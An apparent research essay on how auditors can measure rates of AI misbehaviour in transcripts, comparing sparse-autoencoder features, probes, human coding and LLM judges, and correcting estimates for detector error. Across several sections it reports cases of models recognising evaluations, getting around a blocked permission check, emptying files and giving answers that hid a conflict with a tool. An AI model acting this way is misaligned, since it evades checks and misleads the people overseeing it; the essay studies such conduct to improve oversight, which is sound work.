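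Three datasets tested lie-detection probes by reversing associations the probes might have learned. In one, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that has learned to associate lies with disobedience will flag the correct answer as a lie. In another, the false answer was the more likely continuation, and in the third it was the one a character privately believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

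Their definition counts false statements made in character as lies, which is debatable, but the method works with other definitions too. They also trained a new probe on examples that included correct answers given against instructions, and it passed all three tests. So the activations contained usable information about truth, and the earlier probes probably failed largely because of their training examples. Correcting an SAE feature in the same way would require supervised training, but an auditor can use such tests to reject one.

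Real transcripts can also serve as known groups. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both sessions were about designing evaluations, so the method had again picked up a mention of the concept.

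### Length, topic and language

Long transcripts need a separate check when the score is a maximum. If each token has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off a false flag, independently of the others, a transcript of n tokens has this chance of getting at least one:

P(false flag) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

That is about 2% for 2,000 tokens and 39% for 50,000. A new version of the model that works for longer would therefore appear to misbehave more, even if nothing else had changed. The auditor can compare transcripts of similar length or take the same number of tokens from each. Neither method is perfect, because a longer session also gives the model more opportunities to misbehave.

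A "security bypass" feature will probably fire more often if customers start using the assistant for security research, so the auditor can check for the effect of topic by comparing the versions on the same tasks. Language is easier to test, because the auditor can translate a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts and run the reader model again. If the flags disappear in translation, the feature was probably responding to particular English words. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that many SAE features focus on syntax or on the specific tokens used to express a decision. Templeton and colleagues describe their features as multilingual, but they used a large commercial model, and a small reader model may do worse.

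### What counts as independent confirmation?

Auditors often back up a feature with a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model. One turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training reduces the average error,

‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the rebuilt vector. The text has a similar role to the list of active features in an SAE.

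Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between these texts and SAE features, although the texts were often more specific than the features, which made them hard to compare. Agreement makes it less likely that a finding comes from a bad feature label. But both methods work from the model's activations. If those activations represent guilt because the model is discussing guilt, both methods will detect guilt, but that won't show that the model did anything wrong. The hallucinations in these texts also didn't become rarer with training, though broad themes and claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable.

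Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Further analysis suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who treated a "deception" feature and these descriptions as independent evidence might have concluded that it had.

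Another of their cases is much better confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses, and they found examples when they searched the data. This is independent evidence because the search could have found nothing, however convincing the descriptions were.

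Methods that use the same activations don't always agree. Anthropic used two methods to measure whether Mythos Preview recognised that it was being evaluated, one based on an autoencoder's descriptions and the other on a probe, and found that their results were only weakly correlated. The four examples in the system card come from transcripts that both methods flagged. This makes each example more credible, but doesn't show that either method is accurate in general.

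Steering can also show that a feature influences a behaviour without showing that it tracks that behaviour. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic describes a feature that fires when Claude reads a scam email. When researchers amplified it strongly, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do. Anthropic concludes that features like this help cause behaviour and don't merely accompany concepts in the text. That conclusion is fair, but because the feature also fires when Claude is only reading, it would be useless for counting how many scams Claude writes, even though it would pass a steering test.

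A feature that fails a steering test may still detect the behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B up and down, and the model kept lying about its role in a game. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception and controlling it don't always go together. Steering can also have opposite effects at different strengths. In some of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, amplifying a feature moderately made misconduct more common, while amplifying it further led the model to refuse.

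Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used steering to test their measure of evaluation awareness. When they added an "evaluation" direction to the activations, the autoencoder mentioned evaluations more often. This shows that the autoencoder can detect the direction, but it is a weak test because the researchers had just added nearly the same thing it detected. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic was a better test because it changed the input rather than the activations. The measure fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting also removed exam-like wording, so some of the fall may reflect a change in format.

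### The "guilt and shame" feature

In the emptied-files episode, Anthropic took activity in the "guilt and shame" feature as a sign that the model represented its own action as wrong. That activity suggests only that the model's activations had something in common with those produced by texts about guilt. The feature might also fire when a solution is merely unsatisfactory, or when the model expects the user to be annoyed.

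Elsewhere in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic is more cautious about similar evidence. In the blocked-permission case, the descriptions of the model's activations presented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the secrecy and policy-violation features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The "guilt" feature could likewise be active without the model believing it had done something wrong.

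This matters because such findings can become general claims about a model's state of mind. In its June card, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it behaves recklessly. A feature can support such a claim only if it distinguishes actions the model represents as wrong from those that merely involve risk, rules or apologies.

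Anthropic could test the "guilt" feature by replaying the file episode with small changes. In one version, the user would say beforehand that emptying the files is fine. In another, the model would read a log of a different program emptying them. If the feature fired as strongly in both versions as in the original, its firing wouldn't be evidence that the model represented its own action as wrong.

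## How do the features compare with human coders and with other automated coders?

To find out how often a feature is right, an auditor needs a separate record of what happened in each transcript. For most behaviours, this record usually comes from human coders.

### Building the comparison

The coders' rules go in a codebook, which defines the behaviour and settles borderline cases, such as an assistant that skips a test but says so. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) gives a good example of how to write one. Parikh put 60 language models through conversations in which a user insists on something false, asks for a document the model shouldn't write, or wants praise for a bad plan. After reading 40 transcripts, Parikh noted 97 codes, grouped them into categories, tried out the draft, revised it once and froze it. The final codebook records whether the model held its position or gave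 in, and 17 ways of doing so, such as warning the user. Parikh tried a third version but dropped it because it made the automated coders agree more with each other but not with any person.

At least two people then code the same transcripts independently, without seeing the feature scores, which could sway them. With only one coder, nobody can tell whether another person would apply the definition the same way. Desai and colleagues found six measurement tasks in which social scientists used human labels as the standard without reporting how well the coders agreed.

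The transcripts should not have been used to write the codebook or the feature's label. They also need to include a random sample of transcripts the feature did not flag, since any cases it missed will be among those.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two people code 1,000 transcripts for workarounds:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 10 |
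| First coder: no | 10 | 970 |

The two coders agree on 980 of 1,000 transcripts, or 98%, but they would have agreed just as often if the second coder had answered "no" every time without reading anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each coder answers "yes" 2% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, compared with zero for the coder who always answers "no".

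Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In this example it is also about 0.49. Alpha can handle more than two coders, transcripts that some coders skipped, and ratings on a scale, where confusing a 4 with a 5 should count for less than confusing a 1 with a 5.

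The choice of chance correction can greatly change the agreement score for rare behaviours. Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when a category is rare, gives 0.98 for the same table. An auditor could report either 0.49 or 0.98 without an arithmetic error, so it is best to publish the four counts as well.

### When the human coders disagree

Parikh and two student assistants coded 50 new transcripts for the 17 ways of holding firm or giving in. Agreement among the three of them was 0.46 (alpha), compared with 0.66 among six LLM coders on the same transcripts. When people agree this weakly, a poor match between a feature and one coder may be due to an unclear definition as much as to a bad feature.

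Researchers often resolve disagreements by adjudication, in which someone reviews the disputed codes and makes a final decision. Parikh adjudicated by comparing the human codes with the LLM coders' codes, which raised the human alpha to 0.79. Parikh's own revised codes then agreed with the LLM majority at 0.83. But at least three LLM coders had already proposed 112 of the 113 codes that Parikh added to the human sets. For the code "held and warned", agreement with the LLM coders was 0.87 after adjudication. Before adjudication, it was between 0.34 and 0.38 for two of the three people.

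Parikh acknowledges that this is partly circular, but has some evidence that the changes corrected real oversights. The changes also raised Parikh's agreement on warnings with one of the assistants, who had never seen the LLM coders' work, from 0.26 to 0.80. An auditor can avoid the circularity by settling disputes without looking at the feature scores, and by reporting agreement both before and after adjudication.

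### The missing comparison

No published study appears to score SAE features against model transcripts coded by people in this way. Yan and colleagues collected expert ratings and ran user studies for their Diplomacy features, but those address a different question.

The closest evidence, from topic models, isn't encouraging. In the app review study by Hossain and colleagues, the topics agreed poorly with the human codes. *Combining Automatic Coding and Instructor Input to Generate ENA Visualizations* (2023) used keywords from a four-topic LDA model to code posts in an online class discussion. Agreement with human coding was moderate for one code, weak for another and minimal for the rest. SAE features use context that keywords ignore, so they may well do better, but nobody has measured the difference.

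Audits of the labels that language models assign to conversations show how features should be audited, but these audits often have the same gap. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to sort 489,283 user replies by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the assistant's answer. One person then reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and confirmed 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively.

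Those are good figures for precision, but as Biswas and Lin point out, they don't show how many cases the model missed or whether a second person would have agreed. That missing information could change an audit's conclusion. If a feature flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and reviewers confirm 90, its precision is 90%, however many cases it missed among the other 900. If 1% of those 900 contain the behaviour, the feature caught 91% of all cases, but if 10% do, it caught only half.

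In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled overlapping cases, and the later audits covered negative as well as positive labels. In one audit, they checked 450 opening messages for an explicit wish to learn something. The language model had labelled 300 of them positive and 150 negative.

The reported scores imply that people confirmed about 231 of the 300 positive labels and found about 8 missed cases among the 150 negative ones, so the model caught 97% of the true cases in the audit. But the audit deliberately included extra positives. Only 32% of all the conversations had a positive label, and weighting the audit to match lowers the share caught to roughly 87%. Oversampling flagged transcripts is sensible when a behaviour is rare, as long as the auditor weights the results afterwards.

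### LLM judges instead of people

An LLM judge can code every transcript, but its codes also need to be checked against human coding. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best kappa, 0.51, and agreed with the experts 85% of the time. The correction for chance can't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes ties, but the kappa probably includes them.

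A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers. Repeating the same test also doesn't reveal every problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main judge in the work by Jiang and colleagues, gave very consistent verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, but the rate at which it chose the first answer differed by 12.5 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Jiang and colleagues mostly had it assess single responses, so this bias shouldn't affect their counts, but a judge can make other mistakes just as consistently.

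Errors do the most damage when they differ between the groups an auditor wants to compare. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes. For ten of the codes, the errors depended on characteristics of the people interviewed, and for "low educational ambition" they were large enough to reverse a relationship in the data. The task itself did not cause this bias, since a supervised model trained on the human codes had biased errors for only one code.

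In an audit, a judge might recognise workarounds more easily in one model's writing style than in another's. Parikh looked for this bias and found none, but notes that 50 transcripts can rule out only a large one.

The prompt can also change what the judge measures. Pita cites work on moral themes in which GPT-4, asked separately about each theme, found only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as "authority". When another team listed all the themes at once, GPT-4 applied "authority" so freely that fewer than one in five of those codes were right. Its results for "care" were much more stable, so an auditor can't assume a prompt that works for one behaviour will work for another.

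Pita's remedy is to split a construct into parts, have the model support its answer on each part with a quotation, and combine the answers by a fixed rule. For a workaround, the judge would label separately whether a check applied, whether the assistant avoided it and whether the user had given permission. The auditor could then see which part went wrong. The judge could still choose an answer first and then select quotations to fit it, so people should check its answers on the parts as well.

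However, disagreement with people doesn't always mean the judge is worse. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five language models code 2,560 messages from teachers, using 72 codes. They measured agreement by dividing the number of codes two coders shared by the number either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models.

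An education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing where each set came from. When one set was a person's and the other a model's, and the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's set 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. For several codes, the expert preferred the models' reading to one that the human coders shared.

The three people trained together, so some of their agreement may reflect habits they picked up from each other, and one expert's preferences can't establish who was right. Still, the result is a good reason to read the transcripts where a feature and the coders disagree before counting every disagreement as the feature's error.

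### When language models check each other's work

In many SAE analyses, language models handle every step that involves interpretation. In Jiang and colleagues' work, language models wrote the feature labels, turned the labels into hypotheses and judged whether the hypotheses were true. In a separate test of how well SAE features group texts, a language model described each group and then tried to assign the texts to the right groups from those descriptions. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which applies SAEs to Reddit posts, used GPT-4.1-mini to write three candidate labels for each feature and kept the one with the best F1 score. Such methods usually compute that score from a language model's annotations too.

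The judge can catch some bad labels, but not when it makes the same mistake as the labelling model. For example, a feature might fire when an assistant postpones a test until the user confirms something. If the labelling model labels this "skips a test" and the judge also counts postponing as skipping, the hypothesis will pass. The auditor will then report misconduct where a programmer would see ordinary caution.

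Using a judge from another company helps only with quirks specific to one family of models. Parikh removed each company's LLM coders in turn and found that the differences between companies remained, which makes it unlikely that those differences came from coders favouring models from their own company. This result doesn't rule out a misreading shared by all the coders.

A check that involves no language model is better evidence, where one exists. For example, Parikh found that the results of a simple text search for empathetic phrases correlated at 0.71 with how often the LLM coders had marked models as empathetic. The finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro often opens with "Of course!" would be even easier to check, by counting the phrase. Concealment and manipulation have no such phrase to count, so people have to code them.

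### Features against trained probes

Once people have coded some transcripts, the auditor could use them to train a detector as well as to test the SAE feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared standard probes with probes trained on SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. The standard probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation vector. The SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on only the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them.

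Almost any method will win on some of 113 tasks, so the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help someone who had to choose a method in advance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, first choosing only from standard methods and then from standard methods plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

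SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when there were as few as two training examples, when the classes were very unequal, or when some training labels were wrong. This was unexpected, since a dictionary of ready-made concepts should leave less to learn from poor data. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than the standard probe. One feature for the phrase "living room" had a 99% chance of ranking an English text with the phrase above one without it. On French translations this fell to 64%, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

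Most of these probes used only the last token of each text, while auditors usually take a feature's maximum over a whole transcript. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes each feature's maximum on 60 of the tasks, the SAE probes' win rate rose from about 2% to 20%. It fell to 9% once the standard probes could also use every token. An earlier study favoured SAEs, possibly because it compared them with probes that combined tokens in a weak way.

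An auditor who chooses a feature by its label, without labelled examples, may pick the wrong one. The best feature for recognising places in Italy was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

The SAE did have one advantage. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the labels seemed to be wrong. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text did better than the standard probe, probably because it had not learned from the faulty labels. This result is tentative because the corrected labels came from a vote among three language models. The standard probe also helped to reveal the faulty labels, so the SAE wasn't essential for finding them.

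### Known behaviours and unknown ones

Peng and colleagues accept these results and those of a study by Wu and colleagues of 500 concepts, in which four methods, including prompting a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did. They reason that an SAE's features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations they are computed from, and usually contain less because they don't reconstruct the activations perfectly.

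Their case for using SAEs to discover concepts rests on a difference between the tests. The results are unfavourable to SAEs when the researcher supplies the concept, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and favourable when the concept is the answer, as in "what makes people click on a headline?" The answer can be a familiar concept, such as surprise. It is unknown only in that the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

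By this argument, SAE features are a poor choice for measuring most of the behaviours on an auditor's list. The auditor can name deception, sabotage and reward hacking in advance, so a probe or a judge is likely to measure them better. SAE features are more useful for noticing behaviours that nobody had listed, like Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguities. The auditor can then define the new behaviour, have people code examples and measure it by another method.

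Language models can also find unlisted behaviours without SAEs. In a side experiment, Parikh had models build their own codebooks from the same 40 transcripts. One that knew nothing about the study arrived at 15 of the 17 categories of manner, and one given a single sentence of description arrived at all 17. Other models were much worse at predicting which categories would work as measures. Their predictions of which ones two human readers would apply consistently correlated at only 0.28 with the readers' actual agreement, which is hard to tell from chance with just 17 categories.

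SAEs can also be useful for concepts known in advance. Peng and colleagues mention newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts, especially when cost matters. Jiang and colleagues also had some success with properties named in advance, such as tone or style of reasoning. They wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts and ranked the texts by features whose labels matched the query. This generally did as well as or better than searching with ordinary embeddings or keywords. But the comparison didn't include trained probes, and a language model judged which texts were relevant.

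The strongest practical argument for SAEs is that the auditor can reuse one set of feature values for every new question. With 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, a judge that answers one question at a time would process 50 million tokens per question, or two billion for 40 questions. The SAE would process the 50 million only once. Putting several questions in one prompt reduces the judge's total, but the answers may then affect each other.

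Probes also take little compute to run, and a single pass can serve many of them. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled examples, which the auditor needs for each behaviour before a probe can detect it. An SAE feature can flag transcripts without labelled examples, but the auditor still needs them to check whether its flags are right, and may then have enough to train a probe.

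## Can imperfect labels still give a trustworthy rate of misbehaviour?

An imperfect test can still give an accurate rate. Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people, and an auditor can estimate the rate of misbehaviour from a feature's flags in the same way. But serious misbehaviour may be much rarer than the feature's errors, which would make its rate hard to estimate.

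Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts of a coding assistant, and the assistant works around a check in 1,000 of them. An auditor flags the 1% of transcripts that score highest on a "works around a check" feature, much as Anthropic did with its 99th-percentile threshold. The numbers are invented:

| | Workaround | No workaround | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 989,600 | 990,000 |
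| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

This feature catches 60% of the workarounds (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.06% of the other transcripts unflagged (its specificity). It is useful because a reviewer who opens a flagged transcript is 60 times as likely to find a workaround as one who opens a transcript at random. But only 6% of flagged transcripts contain a workaround, and an auditor who used the flag rate as the rate of workarounds would report 1%, ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

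### Correcting for known errors

The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real cases and false flags. If θ is the true rate and p is the flag rate, then

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the classical correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a method for correcting the rate measured by an imperfect screening test, using the test's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, applies it to a judge's verdicts.

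With the exact error rates from the table, the formula returns 0.1%. The numerator is the flag rate (1%) minus the rate of false flags (0.94%), which leaves only about 0.06%, so a slight error in the specificity can change the estimate greatly. Entering 0.995 instead of 0.9906 gives 0.84%, rounding to 0.99 gives zero, and entering 0.989 gives a negative estimate. Errors in the sensitivity have much less effect. Entering 0.8 instead of 0.6 gives 0.07%, and entering 0.4 gives 0.15%.

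In practice, the auditor has to estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have coded. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, n is the number of transcripts with automated flags, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of coded cases and non-cases. When a behaviour is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. With 2,000 coded non-cases, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.37 percentage points. This is smaller than the raw flag rate's error of 0.9 points, but still nearly four times the rate the auditor wants to estimate. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take roughly 100,000 coded non-cases.

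### Correcting with a random sample

The auditor doesn't need to estimate the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the automated rate and subtract its average error in a random sample that people have coded:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i − (1/n) Σ (f_j − Y_j)

The first sum runs over the N transcripts that have only automated flags, and the second over the n coded ones. For each transcript, f is 1 if the feature flags it and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the coders find a workaround and 0 otherwise. So f − Y is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 when the feature and the coders agree.

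Correcting the rate for the error found in the coded transcripts removes the bias, because a random sample has, on average, the same error as the whole collection, whatever the cause. The coded transcripts must be a random sample of the population under study, and the auditor must choose the feature and its threshold without looking at them.

A typical sample of 2,000 from the invented collection would contain 19 false flags, one correct flag and one missed workaround. The estimate would then be 1% − (19 − 1)/2,000 = 0.1%, which is the true rate. But a sample could easily contain 14 false flags, which would give an estimate of 0.35%, or 24, which would give −0.15%. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the true rate.

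The auditor would do better to ignore the feature and count the workarounds in the coded sample, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) acknowledge in *PPI++* that inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than human labels alone. To fix this, they multiply the automated part of the estimate by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the flags. Here the best λ is about 0.06, which roughly amounts to treating each flag as a 6% chance of a workaround. The standard error is then about 2% lower than with human coding alone, and the auditor could get the same improvement by coding about 70 more transcripts. Desai and colleagues likewise note that improvements from such methods tend to be small.

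### Coding more of the flagged transcripts

A random sample of 2,000 contains only two workarounds on average, and has a 14% chance of containing none. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, let the auditor sample some kinds of transcript more heavily. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every transcript a corrected value:

Ỹ_i = g_i + (R_i / π_i)(Y_i − g_i)

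The prediction g_i can be the flag itself or the output of a model trained on other coded transcripts. R_i is 1 if people coded the transcript and 0 if they didn't, and π_i is the probability that the auditor would select it for coding. The estimated rate is the average of Ỹ over the whole collection.

Because R_i equals 1 with probability π_i, the ratio R_i/π_i averages 1 over repeated samples. The two g_i terms then cancel on average, leaving Y_i. A poor prediction therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The auditor must know every π_i, and none of them can be zero. Coding only flagged transcripts breaks this rule, and so does picking transcripts because they look interesting. A sample from last month's version of the assistant can't correct the rate for this month's version.

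Suppose people code 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts and 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. Each coded transcript then represents 10 transcripts, including itself, if it was flagged, or 990 if it wasn't. On average, the coders find 60 workarounds in the flagged sample, which represent 600 in the whole flagged group, or 0.06% of the collection. A 95% confidence interval for the flagged group's total runs from about 450 to 750. An auditor who forgot to apply these weights and divided 60 by 2,000 would report a rate of 3%.

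All these methods assume the human codes are correct. If the true rate of workarounds is about one in 1,000 transcripts, and coders also wrongly see a workaround in one of every 1,000 ordinary transcripts, the estimated rate will roughly double. Li and colleagues note that such methods also typically assume the labels measure the intended construct. If the codebook counts permitted shortcuts as workarounds, the correction will give a good estimate of a rate that includes permitted behaviour.

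### The cases the feature missed

The 400 missed workarounds are scattered among 990,000 transcripts, so a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about two-thirds of the time, and the estimated rate will then be 0.06%. In roughly a quarter of samples, the coders will find exactly one, which represents 990 transcripts and raises the estimate to about 0.16%. The estimates average 0.1% over many samples, but the auditor has only one sample. The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.07 from coding 2,000 transcripts at random.

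Finding no workaround among 1,000 unflagged transcripts is weak evidence that there are none. If 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts contained a workaround, a sample of that size would miss them all 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with nearly 3,000 missed workarounds and a total rate of about 0.36%, in which case the feature would have flagged only one workaround in six.

The standard interval doesn't reflect this problem because its estimate of uncertainty comes from the variation in the coded sample, and there is none when all 1,000 answers are identical. The interval would run from about 0.045% to 0.075% and exclude the true rate. This happens in two-thirds of samples, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about a third of the time. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests a newer way of combining predictions with human labels, also reports intervals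 that contained the true value far less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events.

If people code m transcripts and find no cases, the upper limit on the rate is, as a rule of thumb, about 3/m. To show that fewer than 0.01% of the unflagged transcripts contain workarounds, they would have to code about 30,000 of them and find none. A better feature would leave fewer workarounds among the unflagged transcripts, but people would still have to code just as many transcripts to establish that limit.

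Staging known cases takes less work. If the feature flags 120 of 200 workarounds that the auditor has staged, its sensitivity is about 60%. Dividing the estimated 600 flagged workarounds by 0.6 then gives an estimate of about 1,000 in total. This assumes that the feature flags natural workarounds as often as staged ones. It may not, especially if absorption makes it miss a kind of workaround that the auditor didn't think to stage.

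A check of unflagged texts is also easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports using a language model to flag posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found disclosures in six of 361 unflagged ones, or 1.7%. The paper calls this the false negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare, but the false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the model missed. If the model had flagged 2% of all posts (an invented figure), it would have missed about half the disclosures.

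### Errors that differ between models

Many audits compare two versions of a model. A feature's errors cancel out in this comparison only if the feature makes the same errors on both versions. In this invented example, the auditor uses the same activation threshold for both, because flagging the top 1% of each version's transcripts would automatically make the flag rates equal. The last row corrects every flag rate using the old version's sensitivity and specificity.

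| | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of workarounds | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Specificity | 99.06% | 98.50% | 99.06% |
| Flag rate | 1.00% | 1.56% | 1.00% |
| Corrected rate | 0.10% | 1.05% | 0.10% |

Version A behaves no worse than the old version, but it talks about checks more often, so the feature falsely flags it more often. The raw rate rises by about half, and the correction turns this into a tenfold rise. Version B works around checks twice as often as the old version, but in ways the feature tends to miss, so the increase does not show up.

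Lee and colleagues show that an auditor can reuse the same correction when the share of true cases changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where the errors also depend on the model being judged. The judge, Mistral Large, marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Using the same correction for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

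The shared correction made the estimate worse because it divides any mismatch by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. This judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler estimated the error rates separately for each model, the corrected difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A version of PPI++ with separate samples got the direction right and put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval also excluded the true gap.

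Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treats a large difference as a warning. A small difference gives little reassurance when the behaviour is rare. In the table, the old version and version A have J values of 0.591 and 0.585, but their corrected rates differ tenfold. Fiedler found a milder case in mathematics. The two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

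The safest approach is to have people code a separate random sample of transcripts from each version, without telling them which version they are reading. When the behaviour is rare, the samples must be large. People would need to code about 23,500 transcripts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with random samples alone.

### How often uncorrected labels mislead

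Researchers have measured how much uncorrected labels distort results, but they used labels from language models, not SAE features, and mostly studied categories much more common than misconduct. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. Even highly accurate labels can bias a result if their errors all push it in the same direction.

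They also estimated how common various categories were in real texts. On a misinformation dataset, a language model labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but its estimated rates were off by 9 percentage points. Adding 100 human labels and applying their method removed almost all the bias, and the intervals contained the true rate about 96% of the time. For emotions, the uncorrected estimates had an average bias of only 2 points and slightly less total error than the corrected ones, but their intervals contained the true rate only 67% of the time. An auditor couldn't have known that the uncorrected estimates had such small errors without human labels.

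The largest test is closer to an audit that compares two models. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. GPT-4o's error rate, averaged over the two kinds of comparison, was about 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

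The models tested were mostly released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Human labels can also mislead, since a result can fall just above or below the significance threshold by chance. But the errors weren't confined to borderline results, and they were at least as common on tasks where human coders agreed well.

Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections, including design-based supervised learning. These greatly reduced the number of false differences but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones than simply mixing human and automated labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone worked best on average but still led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

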